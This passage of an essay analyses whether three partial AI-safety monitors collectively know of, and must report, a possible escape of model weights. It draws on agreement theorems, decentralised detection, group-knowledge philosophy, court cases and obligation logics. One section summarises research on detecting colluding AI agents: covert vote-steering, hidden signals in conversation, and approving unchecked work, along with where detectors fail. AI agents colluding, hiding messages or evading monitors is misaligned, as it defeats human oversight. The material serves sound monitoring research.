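The monitors come to agree if they announce their figures in turn. Monitor 1 announces 1/2, which is uninformative because it would announce 1/2 in every state. Monitor 2 announces 1/3, which rules out state d for both monitors. Monitor 1 then announces 1/2 again, which is now informative because in state c it would know that there was no hazard. Monitor 2 therefore rules out c and moves to 1/2.

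*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proved that such exchanges always reach agreement if the two people share a prior and each has finitely many possible pieces of information. It also showed that, for any number n, there is a case in which both people repeat the same conflicting figures for n − 1 steps and agree only at step n. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) defines a dialogue as over once neither person will change their mind again. Monitors whose figures have stayed the same for several steps may therefore not have finished their exchange.

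The 1982 paper also confirms that the agreed figure can differ from the one that direct sharing would produce, but says such cases are rare. With probability 1, the exchange leads to the pooled answer in a single step. The two-bit example is an exception, but a small change in the probabilities is enough to make the exchange work. If B's bit is 1 with a probability of 51%, A reports 51% after seeing a 0 and 49% after seeing a 1. A's report now reveals its bit, so B can work out the pooled answer.

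This should give little reassurance to anyone who runs a monitoring system, because B can decode A's report only if the report is exact and B knows how A arrived at it. A dashboard that rounds to the nearest 5% would show both reports as 50%.

Even an exact probability does not show how much evidence it is based on. In Aumann's example, people who initially consider every possible bias of a coin equally likely estimate the probability that its next toss will land heads. Someone who has seen three heads and one tail arrives at 2/3, as does someone who has seen a single toss land heads, so a listener who hears only "2/3" cannot tell how much weight to give it.

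### Designing the messages

Decentralised detection is the engineering study of what separate sensors should transmit. Tsitsiklis's *Decentralized Detection* sets out the standard model, in which each sensor makes an observation and sends one of a limited number of messages to a fusion centre, which decides between the hypotheses. The fusion centre is an aggregator that receives summaries instead of logs, so the scheme suits a supervisor who could not handle all the raw data.

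If the observations are independent given each hypothesis, every sensor should use a likelihood-ratio test. The sensor calculates the likelihood ratio for its observation and picks a message according to which thresholds the ratio exceeds. *The Value of Feedback in Decentralized Detection* (2011) notes that, with a finite set of messages, considering only these rules doesn't worsen the best achievable performance. But the best thresholds for one sensor depend on the rules the others use, as *Cooperative Hypothesis Testing by Two Observers with Asymmetric Information* (2020) shows for two observers.

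The bell-curve model above shows roughly how much this matters. In the table, each scheme's thresholds are set to produce the same number of false alarms, 4,672 per million harmless cases.

| Scheme | Harmless cases in which each monitor signals | Hazards caught out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.5% | 497 |
| Any one of three | 0.16% | 736 |
| At least two of three | 4% | 896 |
| All three | 17% | 852 |
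| The aggregator adds the three scores | (no separate signals) | 971 |

Under the all-three rule, each monitor should signal about a hundred times as often in harmless cases as under the any-one rule. Whoever sets A's threshold therefore needs to know how the aggregator will use A's signal. Low thresholds worked badly when every monitor alerted the staff directly, but they are sensible when the signals go to an aggregator that acts only when all three monitors signal. Adding the monitors' scores works best, because a vote treats a score just above the threshold the same as an extreme one.

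Tsitsiklis warns against treating a sensor's message as a judgement about which hypothesis is true, because the messages that are best for the fusion centre may be very poor judgements. In the odds example, anyone who took A's signal to mean "there is a hazard" would be wrong 98% of the time. But if the company therefore told its monitors to report only when their own evidence made a hazard more likely than not, no monitor would ever report, and the company would miss even the 512 hazards in which all three detectors signal.

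Finding good rules for the sensors is harder than finding one for the aggregator. *Decentralized Detection with Many Sensors* (2025) describes the aggregator's part as a classical problem in which, once the sensors' rules are fixed, choosing the most probable hypothesis given the messages produces the fewest errors. But *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) states that without certain independence assumptions, finding the best overall design is computationally intractable even with only two hypotheses.

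*Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems* (Tsitsiklis and Athans, 1985) studies a related problem of "silent coordination", in which processors must make compatible decisions without communicating. An efficient algorithm exists for two processors with two options each. If one of them has a third option, or if there are three processors, the problem becomes NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient algorithm that solves every case.

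The route messages take also matters. Tsitsiklis reports poor performance from a long chain of sensors in which each combines its own observation with a summary from the previous one. An escalation procedure that passes a summary from office to office has the same structure.

### Detectors that pool signals from several agents

Researchers have begun to build aggregators for groups of AI agents. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) try to detect agents that secretly work together. Each agent has its own probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes as it processes text). One central monitor combines the probes' results.

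The researchers trained the probes on 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents discusses a choice and votes. In the collusion runs, two of the agents first agree in a private channel to steer the vote. The researchers then tested the detector, without retraining it, on six other kinds of task, such as sabotaging a code review or manipulating a stock price. They also tested it on a blackjack game in which one agent hides the card count in ordinary table talk for a partner to decode.

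Three of their five ways of combining the evidence reduce each agent to a single suspicion score. Peak Suspicion takes the highest score, much like the any-one rule. Deception Split subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. The Asymmetry Probe gives a classifier several statistics about how the scores are spread. The other two methods use the activations directly. Sorted Concatenation gives a classifier all four agents' activations in order of suspicion, and Activation Alignment measures how similar the agents' activations are.

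Rose and colleagues measure success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen collusion run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the blackjack game, the best method for each of four open-weight models reached 0.99 or 1.00. Claude models that read only the transcripts could not tell the runs apart without examples, and Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of the 20 collusion runs even with examples from the training scenarios. On the six other families, the best average was 0.93 for Llama 3.1 70B but 0.72 for GPT-OSS 20B. GPT-OSS 20B produced usable collusion runs in only three of those families.

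No method was best in every case. This is to be expected statistically, because the ideal test depends on how many agents are colluding and how strongly collusion affects their scores, and the monitor knows neither. Peak Suspicion and Deception Split follow from likelihood-ratio tests only if the agents' scores are independent, an assumption that Rose and colleagues concede will generally fail.

A method with a high AUROC can also provide only weak evidence of collusion when it flags a run. With a threshold that flags 1% of honest runs, the best method on the six families caught 38% of the collusion runs, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 38. If the prior odds of collusion were 1 to 1,000, one flag would raise its probability to less than 4%, and a second, independent flag would raise it to about 59%.

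For this reason, Rose and colleagues propose accumulating evidence over successive interactions. In the simplest version, the monitor multiplies the likelihood ratios as they arrive and stops when the product reaches 100. If there is no collusion, the product has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however long the monitor watches. At prior odds of 1 to 1,000, though, a product of 100 implies only a 9% probability of collusion. Rose and colleagues have not yet tested this approach at scale.

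The detector did worse in larger groups. Peak Suspicion had an AUROC of 0.84 on the six families with four Qwen3 32B agents, but only 0.51 with two colluders among eight agents. This is perhaps because an honest agent is more likely to get a high score by chance when there are more of them. Sorted Concatenation's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.64, but was 0.74 when four of the eight agents colluded. All the methods remained almost perfect in the blackjack game.

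The most telling test used uninstructed collusion. Pairs of agents had to check each other's work, but a software bug hid too much of it for them to do so properly. At least one agent approved the work anyway in 229 of 480 rounds, and the agents explicitly mentioned the coordination in only two of those. The three methods that rely on single scores did no better than chance, while Activation Alignment reached 0.64 and Sorted Concatenation 0.73. These results are consistent with summary scores discarding information that matters only in combination, but they are weak evidence, since Activation Alignment was the worst method on the six families for three of the four models. Rose and colleagues are also unsure whether the agents were colluding or just judging badly.

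Their method needs access to the activations of every agent, which a company has for models it runs itself but not for another company's agents. Other detectors use the agents' messages. *BlindGuard* (2025) treats a conversation as a network and describes each agent by its own responses, the responses of agents directly connected to it, and the state of the whole system. It needs the last two because malicious agents may coordinate or influence others indirectly. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) summarises the theme of the whole dialogue and measures how far each agent departs from it, both in whole sentences and in individual words or word fragments.

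A careful attacker can keep such departures small. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) tests detectors on malicious inputs that copy the format and style of harmless ones and differ only in their hidden intent and false information. The paper's own detector again uses activations.

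## When scattered information counts as the group's knowledge

Step 2 of the argument for a collective duty moves from "the pooled information shows that the hazard exists" to "the group knows of the hazard". If "knows" means distributed knowledge, the step is trivial. But most philosophers who write about group knowledge mean something more demanding, and few would say that the three monitors know of the hazard before they have talked. American courts disagree on similar questions about companies and police forces.

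The answer may depend on whether the monitors are three departments of one company or work for three firms that have no dealings with each other. Step 2 is more likely to hold for the single company, so that case comes first.

### What the members know or accept

On the summative view, a group knows only what its members know. *Epistemic Issues and Group Knowledge* (Boddy, 2014) traces this view to the philosopher Anthony Quinton, who held that ascribing a mental state to a group is an indirect way of ascribing it to its members. "The company knows" then means that everyone in the company knows, or at least that somebody does. Nobody in the company knows of the hazard, so on this view the company does not know of it either.

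The usual objection is that groups seem to know things that are too large for any one member. In *Group Knowledge, Questions, and the Division of Epistemic Labour*, Habgood-Coote gives the example of NASA specialists building a space shuttle, where the programmer, the chemist and the engineer each know how to do their own part and nothing about the other parts. He also reanalysed a survey in which Jenkins and colleagues gave 116 people a similar case and asked them to rate statements from 1 to 7. The average rating was 6.48 for the claim that the group knew how to do the task, 3.10 for the claim that any member did, and 1.68 for the claim that each member did.

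A defender of the summative view can reply that people speak loosely. Habgood-Coote himself accepts that we sometimes say a group knows something when it is only in a position to know it. The shuttle example also supports step 2 less than it might seem to, because the specialists' separate pieces of knowledge come together in a finished shuttle, whereas nothing has brought the monitors' records together.

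Members' private views matter less on joint acceptance accounts. For Margaret Gilbert, a group believes something when its members have openly committed themselves to believing it as a body. A committee can therefore hold that a plan is sound even if some members privately doubt it. Raimo Tuomela gives the main role to "operative members", such as a company's directors, who have the authority to settle the group's view. Knowledge also requires that the accepted view be true and well supported. Neither the monitors nor the directors have accepted anything about the hazard, so on these accounts too the company does not know about it.

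Habgood-Coote objects that groups can know things before they commit to anything. Suppose the members of a rowing club each look after one room during a party and remember everyone who came in. He thinks the club already knows who came to the party, even though nobody has combined their memories. But he concedes that there may also be a legitimate sense of group knowledge that requires commitment. A more important difficulty for monitoring is that requiring commitment would let the directors keep the company ignorant by declining to take a view, even after the three monitors had compared their records and told them about the hazard. A defender could say that the company would then be at fault for refusing to know, but many people would say that it knew perfectly well.

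Jennifer Lackey's account in *The Epistemology of Groups* (2020) ties a group's knowledge to the beliefs of its operative members. Hiller and Randall (2022) explain in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge* that, on her account, a group has a justified belief only if some of those members have that justified belief themselves. No one at the company believes that the hazard exists, so the company does not meet this condition.

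Lackey's main reason is that knowledge should guide action. In one of her examples, the 47 members of a United Nations population commission separately enter data into a computer. The computer calculates that the Latino birth rate in the United States is rising and automatically sends this result to a newspaper. No member is aware of the result. Lackey argues that if the members then had to vote on more funding for programmes for Latinos, they would vote no, because they would have no evidence of an increase. The commission's supposed knowledge would not help explain its vote. The three monitors would also vote against shutting down the rented machines if asked today.

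Hiller and Randall answer that an unprepared vote is the wrong test. A person caught off guard may also fail to act on what she knows. If the commission had decided in advance to vote according to the computer's result, its vote would have reflected the data even though no member had seen that result. They also cite the USS Palau, a navy ship that Edwin Hutchins studied. Its crew keeps it on course although no single sailor knows its position.

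This reply is persuasive for groups that have such a rule or crew. The monitors have neither, so the reply does not defend step 2 in the original example. Lackey and her critics disagree about cases in which a machine combines the records and no person reads the result.

### How the group is organised

Other philosophers think that a group can know something no member has even considered, if it is organised in the right way. Alexander Bird requires that the group characteristically produce statements, that it have mechanisms that make those statements likely to be true, and that the statements feed into its actions or further thinking. His model is science, which has publications, peer review, and policies and research that build on the results. Søren Klausen also defends a liberal account that does not require joint intentions, because he thinks accounts based on them fit poorly with how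 people ascribe knowledge to real organisations.

Lackey takes Bird to hold that a group meeting his conditions knows any truth accessible to the members who need it. On that reading, a company with a working alert system would know of the hazard as soon as the three records were in files an analyst could open.

Her counterexample closely resembles the case of the three monitors. Officer A of the Chicago police knows that a seven-year-old, Jimmy Smith, is missing. Officer B, who lives next door to the family, saw Jimmy leave home in a Frida Kahlo T-shirt but does not know that he is missing. Officer C, on patrol in the next neighbourhood, saw a seven-year-old in a Frida Kahlo T-shirt walking with a man. It seems wrong to say that the department knew where Jimmy probably was and did nothing. Lackey argues that an account based on accessible information cannot distinguish a group that knew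 from one that merely should have known.

Hiller and Randall agree with her about this case but revise the account. In their view, a group knows a fact only if its structure is designed to obtain that kind of information and is working properly. The department had no way to combine the three officers' information, so it did not know. It may still deserve blame, because an auditor who looked into the case would tell it to change how it handles reports.

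Hiller and Randall then vary the example so that each officer files a report with a central system, which matches the three reports, turns on a light and prints a notice. They hold that the department now knows where Jimmy probably is, even if a clerk hands the notice to the mayor without reading it. If the system had broken down without anyone noticing, the department would not know, although every officer would have the same thoughts in both cases. So, unlike the company in the original example, a company whose software joined the three logs and raised an alert would know of the hazard, even before any employee read the alert.

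One objection is that the matching system is a member of the group, so a member does know. Hiller and Randall admit that the line between agents and devices is hard to draw, but they do not think much depends on it. The objection is stronger for AI monitoring than for a police printer. An AI model that reads all three logs and concludes that a copy of the weights has escaped is arguably a monitor that knows of the hazard. If so, the company knows on the summative view as well.

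On Hiller and Randall's account, what a group knows depends on what the group is for. They accept that the scientific community can know a fact that survives only in an old journal, because scientists publish and index their work so that others can find it later. But a police force does not know a clue in its archive if officers search the archive only when a case calls for it. Preventing crime requires police to process information quickly, so access alone is not enough.

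A company may keep logs both to prevent harm and to investigate incidents. On this account, the same three records might count as known for investigation but not for prevention. Hiller and Randall accept a similar result when they say that a basketball team does not know any chess openings, even if it has exactly the same members as a chess club. That may be acceptable for clubs, but a company could use the same reasoning to limit what it "knows" by giving its monitors narrow purposes. Hiller and Randall can reply that the company may be at fault for its ignorance, but they would then be conceding that it did not know.

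On Christian List's account, whether a group knows something depends on its decision procedure. If the three monitors voted on whether there was a hazard, none would have grounds to vote yes. But the company could let the purchasing desk decide whether there had been a rental, the network team whether there had been a transfer, and the security office whether anyone had opened the weights, and then draw the conclusion from their three answers. List calls this a distributed premise-based procedure. The company could reach the right answer this way with the same staff, but in the original example it has not adopted this procedure.

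Habgood-Coote is more generous to information that nobody has combined. His "fragmented knowledge" has four conditions:

1. Members of the group know parts of the answer to a question.
2. The parts combine into a whole answer.
3. The group is disposed to act on the whole answer.
4. It has this disposition because its members know the parts.

For example, the members of a scout group each search a different stretch of a bike path and find no litter. On one view, the group already knows the path is clean before its members report to each other.

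The monitors meet the first two conditions, since each knows whether one of the three events has happened and their answers together determine whether there is a hazard, but they fail the third. Habgood-Coote shows why the third is needed with a string quartet in which the first violinist has learnt both violin parts and the second violinist has learnt neither. Between them the players know every note, but they cannot perform the piece. Similarly, the company has all the information it needs, but nothing connects the places where it is held to an alarm. Habgood-Coote offers his conditions as sufficient for knowledge rather than necessary, so failing one does not by itself show that the group lacks knowledge. But he says that people who cannot act as a group are only in a position to know.

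Habgood-Coote argues that it is useful to say the scouts know even before they report, rather than that they are only in a position to know. People who think the scouts know can predict that they will stop searching, and can tell whom to ask. By the same test, the monitors do not know of the hazard, because anyone who thought they did would wrongly expect them to raise the alarm.

Habgood-Coote thinks that before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI had collective knowledge that the attackers were a threat but failed to use it. The FBI did not share information internally about the attackers' flight training. Samuel Berger, a former national security adviser, later told the commission investigating the attacks that the FBI "didn't know what it did know".

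This is hard to reconcile with his third condition, since the FBI did not act. The two may be compatible if the condition concerns what a group would do in a normal environment when it works as its constitution prescribes. If the FBI's rules called for staff to share such information, it may have been disposed to act in that sense. A company whose rules require teams to send all three logs to an aggregator might then know of the hazard even when one team forgot to send its log. Hiller and Randall would presumably say that the company did not know, because its structure had failed.

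### Whether the members share a question

Any set of people has distributed knowledge, even everyone who happens to be in New York City. Boddy wants a notion that applies only to real groups, so she proposes that a group has "collective knowledge" only of what its members' combined knowledge implies about questions they share. The members must also take an interest in each other as sources. If the group's combined knowledge would answer a member's question, that fact must also matter to that member.

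In *Group Knowledge in Interrogative Epistemology*, Baltag, Boddy and Smets describe distributed knowledge as only an upper limit on a group's potential knowledge, because it assumes that members absorb everything they hear. Suppose a two-person committee has to choose between John and Mary for an academic job. Alan, a philosopher, knows that John's philosophy is slightly better. Betty, a logician, knows that Mary's logic is far better. Both can see that John has much better references. Together these facts are supposed to imply that Mary is the best candidate, so the committee has distributed knowledge that she is. But it will choose according to the issues that both members consider relevant, and if those are only the references, John will get the job.

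The logic treats a question as a way of sorting states into cells, one for each possible answer. In the three-monitor example, which has eight states, the result depends on what the monitors ask. If A asks only whether there has been a rental, it puts 111, where there is a hazard, in the same cell as 100, where there is none. Nothing B or C could report would answer A's question, so the group has distributed knowledge of the hazard but no collective knowledge of it.

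Now suppose that each monitor also asks whether the hazard exists. A sorts the states into three cells: no rental, a rental without a hazard, and a hazard. B and C do the same for their own events. Whether the hazard exists is the only question that all three share, so at 111 the group has collective knowledge that there is a hazard. At 110 it has collective knowledge that there is no hazard, but not that there has been a transfer, because A and C do not ask about transfers.

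However, Boddy also describes collective knowledge as potential common knowledge. Even when the monitors share the question, their collective knowledge is what they would know after sharing their information. At 111 nobody yet knows of the hazard, and the shared question only makes it more likely that the monitors would take in each other's reports.

One objection is that people often learn things they never asked about. A purchasing clerk, for example, might overhear that someone had opened the weights. Boddy can reply that by a person's questions she means the distinctions the person can draw. Someone who cannot tell a tubenose from other features of birds cannot know that petrels are tubenosed. But this reply makes the restriction much weaker, because a clerk who understands the words "weights" and "transfer" would satisfy it even if she cared about neither.

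Baltag and colleagues seem to want a stricter reading, on which the group's members must treat a distinction as relevant as well as be able to draw it. For centuries geographers noticed that the coasts on the two sides of the Atlantic fit together, but they dismissed the fit as a coincidence. On this reading, telling the purchasing desk what hazard its records might bear on would increase what the group could come to know, even before anyone exchanged a record.

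The accounts lead to different conclusions when the company changes how it handles the records. In the second column below, a program combines the records and raises an alert that nobody has read. In the third, the company relies on such a program, but the program has broken down and nobody has noticed.

| Account | Separate records, no program | Unread alert | Broken program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed knowledge | Knows | Knows | Knows |
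| Summative | Does not know | Knows only if the program counts as a member | Does not know |
| Joint acceptance | Does not know | Knows only if the group agreed beforehand to adopt the program's findings | Does not know |
| Lackey | Does not know | Does not know | Does not know |
| Hiller and Randall | Does not know | Knows | Does not know |
| Habgood-Coote | In a position to know | Knows, if the alert would lead to action | May know |
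| Boddy; Baltag and colleagues | Potential only, if all three ask about the hazard | Same | Same |

So step 2 fails for the original company on every account except the one that makes it trivial. It fails even more clearly for the three unconnected firms, which have no common directors, rules, purposes or questions. On Hiller and Randall's account and on Habgood-Coote's, the company could make step 2 true by setting up a process that combines the records and acts on the result. On the other accounts, the company would need more, such as a person who reads the alert.

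### Companies in court

Courts often have to decide what a company knew when its employees each knew only part of the story. The best-known American case is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston. Treasury regulations required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 within fifteen days. Between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer named James McDonough withdrew more than that 31 times. Each time he gave a single teller two to four cheques, all for less than $10,000, and received the cash in one lump sum. The bank filed no reports until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

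The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and other employees knew the remaining parts, the bank knew all of it. McDonough and two former head tellers were acquitted, and the bank was convicted on 31 counts. The First Circuit upheld the conviction and approved the instruction. It reasoned that companies divide their operations into parts, and that a company's knowledge of an operation is the total of what the people running those parts know.

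This supports step 2 less than it appears to, because the facts differed from those of the three monitors. A single teller saw each withdrawal from start to finish, so no one had to combine observations to discover it. The judge's instruction was about adding up what employees knew of the law. The jury also had to find that the bank had acted wilfully, and it could base that finding on "flagrant organizational indifference" to the reporting rules. The verdict therefore does not show that the jurors convicted the bank by adding up what its employees knew.

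Another appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, was much less willing to combine scattered pieces of information in *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010). The company (SAIC) had contracts to advise the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on the recycling and release of radioactive materials. The government sued it under the False Claims Act, a civil statute against knowingly making false claims for government money. It alleged that SAIC had concealed conflicts of interest, including its work as a subcontractor for British Nuclear Fuels on the clean-up of a site in Tennessee. The jury's verdict for the government was worth $6.49 million, according to Gibson Dunn (2011), the law firm that represented SAIC.

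The D.C. Circuit set aside the judgment under the Act and ordered a new trial because the trial judge had given the jury a collective knowledge instruction. The Act requires actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth. Crowell & Moring's *"Collective Knowledge" Rejected* (2010), a law firm's note on the decision, quotes the court's objection to proving a guilty state of mind "by piecing together scraps of innocent knowledge". With that kind of proof, a company could be found dishonest even if each employee had behaved honestly.

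The court still allowed the government to use a contractor's structure as evidence of deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard if that structure kept the contractor from learning the facts that made its claims false. The National Law Review therefore predicted that the next disputes in these cases would be over companies' systems, structures and processes. The court's reasoning is close to Hiller and Randall's treatment of the Chicago police, who did not know where the boy was but could be at fault for having no way to find out.

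The two decisions can be partly reconciled, because a company can possess certain facts without meaning to deceive anyone. Under the instruction in the bank's case, the AI company would know of the rental, the transfer and the opening of the weights, and a jury might well conclude that it knew of the hazard. Under the reasoning in SAIC's case, those facts would not prove a guilty state of mind unless the company had been reckless in keeping its teams apart. Neither decision supports pooling the knowledge of three unconnected firms, because both concern the employees of a single company.

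### When police officers have not talked

American courts also combine what different police officers know. To arrest someone, an officer usually needs probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person has committed a crime. Courts agree that an officer who lacks such grounds may rely on a request from a colleague who has them, as the Supreme Court accepted in *Whiteley v. Warden* (1971). They disagree about cases in which no single officer has enough information. Suppose one officer knows that a robber escaped in a green van with a broken headlight, and another sees a man hide a bag of cash in such a van but has not heard about the robbery. If the second officer arrests the man without speaking to the first, a court has to decide whether to combine what the two officers knew.

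In *Smith v. United States* (1966), the D.C. Circuit said that courts should assess probable cause by the collective information of the police, not only the arresting officer's. Some courts presume that officers who work closely together have shared what they know, while others require evidence that they did. The Tenth Circuit's test in *United States v. Chavez* (2008) is whether officers with separate pieces of information have communicated them. In *United States v. Massenburg* (2011), a case about a frisk, which requires less evidence than an arrest, the Fourth Circuit refused to combine facts that officers had not shared. It worried that an officer who knew she lacked grounds for a search might go ahead anyway, hoping that a colleague had the missing facts.

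That worry does not carry over directly to companies. Knowledge can permit the police to act, so counting information that officers have not shared rewards them for acting without consulting each other. Counting unshared information against a company exposes it to liability instead, which gives it a reason to make its employees talk to each other. The monitors' position is more like the bank's if knowing about the hazard would oblige them to act. Counting their scattered information as knowledge might then encourage them to pool their records, although it might also encourage the company to keep fewer records.

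## From knowledge to obligation: the formal accounts

Even if the three monitors did know of the hazard as a group, step 3 of the argument would still have to derive a duty from that knowledge. Several logicians have defined obligation or blame in terms of what agents know, and their definitions are precise enough to apply to the monitors, but the results differ a good deal. Under one logic, the monitors have no obligations at all before they talk, while under another, groups are to blame for not using information that their members had no way to share.

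### Obligation as knowing that an action is good

Nobody can reasonably expect a doctor to treat a neighbour if she does not know that he is ill. In *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation*, Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan therefore define obligation so that it depends on what the agent knows.

In their logic, a global history is the complete sequence of events so far. An agent's local history contains the events she observed, with an uninformative clock tick in place of every other event. She knows a statement if it is true in every possible global history that would have given her the same local history. This is K_i from the earlier sections, defined over histories instead of states. Messages are also events, so the logic can represent how knowledge spreads.

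Each complete history also has a value, which all the agents share. Only the ranking of the values matters, and the logic leaves it to ethicists or courts to supply it. Obligation then takes two steps:

1. An action is good at a given moment if all the best continuations of the history so far include it.
2. An agent is obliged to perform an action, which must be one that only she can perform, if she knows that it is good.

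If G(a) means "action a is good", agent i's obligation to do a is K_i G(a).

The main example concerns Uma, a physician, and her neighbour Sam. The values include a small loss when Uma embarrasses herself by offering to treat a healthy man.

| | Uma offers treatment | Uma does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Sam is ill | 1 | 0 |
| Sam is healthy | 1 | 2 |

Suppose that Sam is ill. Treating him is good, but Uma has seen no sign of his illness and cannot rule out histories in which he is healthy and the best continuations leave him alone. She therefore does not know that treating him is good, and she is not obliged to treat him. Then Sam's daughter Ann tells her that he is ill. The model contains no history in which Ann lies, so once Uma hears the message, she can rule out every history in which he is healthy, and she acquires the obligation.

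Ann had an obligation too. She had to tell Uma, because she knew that her father, Sam, was ill and that in all the best continuations she told the doctor. This obligation depends on Ann knowing that Uma would treat Sam once told. If Ann had good reason to think that Uma would do nothing, she would not be obliged to tell her. Pacuit and colleagues cover such conditions by assuming "common knowledge of ethicality": everyone acts on the shared values, everyone knows that everyone does, and so on.

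Monitor A is in the position Uma was in before Ann arrived, and nobody in the monitors' case is in Ann's position, because nobody knows of the hazard. The definition obliges A to report the rental only if reporting is strictly better than silence in every state A considers possible. Reporting may well be good at 111, where all three events have happened. But A cannot rule out 100, where the rental is the only event and a report wastes somebody's time, so A has no obligation to report. This would hold even if reports took nobody's time. At 100, the histories with a report would then be exactly as good as those without one, so some of the best continuations would still lack a report.

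Obligations of this kind last until the agent acts, since further information cannot undo knowledge. Ordinary obligations, however, can be removed by new information. For example, Uma may be about to give a patient the usual drug without knowing that he is allergic to it. To cover such cases, Pacuit and colleagues rank histories by plausibility and define a default obligation, which an agent has if the action is good in all the most plausible histories that fit what she has seen. Uma has a default obligation to give the drug until a nurse, Rebecca, tells her about the allergy. Rebecca is obliged to tell her because she knows about both the allergy and Uma's plan.

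The weaker notion of default obligation does not help the monitors either. After a rental, in the most plausible history, an agent is doing an ordinary job. A default obligation depends only on the most plausible histories, so an improbable hazard never creates such an obligation, however terrible the hazard would be.

This logic also does not oblige agents to choose a safe compromise. In Jackson's example, the doctor, Jill, ought to prescribe drug A in the evidence-relative sense, although one of the other two drugs, B or C, would be better. In this logic she has no obligation to prescribe any of the three, because she knows that A is not best and does not know which of B and C is.

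Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, avoids this result by averaging over the states an agent cannot rule out. The agent ought to perform the action with the highest expected value. In the test case, ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts as flood water rises, and a rescuer has enough sandbags to block only one shaft. Blocking the miners' shaft saves all ten, blocking the other saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. The rescuer doesn't know which shaft the miners are in, so she can expect to save five by blocking one and nine by blocking neither. She therefore ought to block neither.

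This kind of rule could oblige A to report a rental even if A does not know that there is a hazard, as long as reporting is a small burden and an escaped model is bad enough. But the rule needs realistic probabilities, which Cignarale leaves to future work, and the paper counts every state as equally likely. After a single rental, A would consider four states possible and would have to put the chance of an escaped model at 25%, so the company would treat every rental as an emergency.

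### The neighbours of Kitty Genovese

Pacuit and colleagues apply default obligation to the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese. A man stabbed her near her home in Queens, New York, in the early hours of 13 March. In the version they repeat, at least 38 neighbours saw or heard part of the attack, and about 35 minutes passed before anybody called the police.

That version is largely wrong. The psychologists Manning, Levine and Collins concluded in 2007 that the evidence did not support the story of 38 people who watched and did nothing. In 2016 *The New York Times*, whose reporting had made the case famous, acknowledged that it had greatly exaggerated the number of witnesses and how much they had perceived. According to its later account, nobody saw the whole attack, many people thought the noise was a quarrel, and two people called the police.

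The analysis is still useful for understanding the story. Every neighbour knows that the best continuations are those in which somebody calls the police, but in some of them the caller is somebody else. No neighbour's own call appears in all of the best continuations, so by the definition nobody has even a default obligation to call. One neighbour, Mr Koshkin, wanted to telephone, but his wife stopped him, saying there must have been 30 calls already. Pacuit and colleagues interpret her as telling him that he had no default obligation.

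They compare this with a man alone on a beach who sees a boy drowning. He assumes nobody else is there to help, so the obligation is his. If 50 people are on the beach, he no longer has that obligation.

This is a weak excuse for the Koshkins. An unnecessary call takes up a minute or two of police time, but if nobody calls, someone may die. If a missing call is 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary one, then on an expected-value view Mr Koshkin ought to have called unless he thought the chance that nobody else would was less than 1 in 10,000. The definition cannot reproduce this reasoning because it depends only on what the best histories have in common.

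The monitors' difficulty is a different one. In the story, everyone sees the danger and nobody knows whose job it is to act. None of the monitors sees a danger at all. (The real neighbours were perhaps closer to the monitors than the story allows, since many of them had heard only fragments that had an innocent explanation.)

But pooling would put the monitors in the same position as the neighbours in the story. Suppose A, B and C have compared their records and all know of the hazard, and any one of them could alert the staff. Every best continuation contains an alert, but some contain only A's, some only B's and some only C's, so none of the monitors is obliged to send one. For the logic to produce an obligation, the company would have to ensure that only one particular monitor's alert would work.

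### Extending the definition to groups

Pacuit and colleagues write in their abstract that the neighbours had an obligation "as a group", but they never define group obligation. All the obligations in their logic belong to single agents, and their models let only one agent act at a time. Cignarale likewise defines obligations for single agents and does not cover simultaneous actions.

A natural way to fill the gap is to say that a group is obliged to perform a joint action s if it has distributed knowledge that s is good, written D_G G(s). Suppose that the staff will shut down the rented machines only if all three monitors send in their records. At 111, the monitors' combined information leaves only one possible state, and every best continuation of that state includes all three monitors sending their records. So the group is obliged to send them, although no single monitor or pair of monitors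 is obliged to do anything.

For an action that a single member i could perform, the laws of distributed knowledge put three notions in order:

K_i G(a) → D_G G(a) → G(a)

If a member is obliged to do something, the group is obliged to have it done, and whatever the group is obliged to have done is in fact good. For the three monitors, the converse of the second implication also holds, because their pooled information identifies the actual state. Their group obligation is therefore to do what would in fact be best. The same is true of any group whose members have together observed every event, since Pacuit and colleagues assume that someone who knew all the events would know all the facts. So the more events a group's members have observed, the closer its supposedly evidence-relative ought comes to the objective one. This is awkward for anyone who wanted the evidence-relative ought to allow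 for ignorance.

The definition also fails in the case that suggested it. Under it, the neighbours in the Genovese story have no group obligation, because the best continuations do not all share the same combination of calls. To avoid this, the definition would have to allow a group to be obliged to bring about a result, such as somebody calling, instead of a specified joint action.

### Blame for what a group could have prevented

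Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, do allow joint actions, but they ask about blame after the event. Philosophers have often held that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she could have prevented it. Naumov and Tao think that when information is incomplete, this principle leads us to blame too many people. In their example, a truck whose brakes have failed is approaching a junction. The driver of a car can avoid it by either speeding up or slowing down, but which one will work depends on the truck's speed, which she does not know. She slows down, and they collide. She had a way to avoid the collision, but a court would probably not hold her responsible. A self-driving car that had received the truck's exact speed by radio and made the same choice would be blamable.

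They call any set of agents a coalition. A coalition C is blamable for an outcome φ, written B_C φ, if two conditions hold:

1. φ happened.
2. There is one joint action for C that would have prevented φ in every initial state that C could not tell apart from the actual one, whatever the agents outside C did.

The knowledge in the second condition is the coalition's distributed knowledge.

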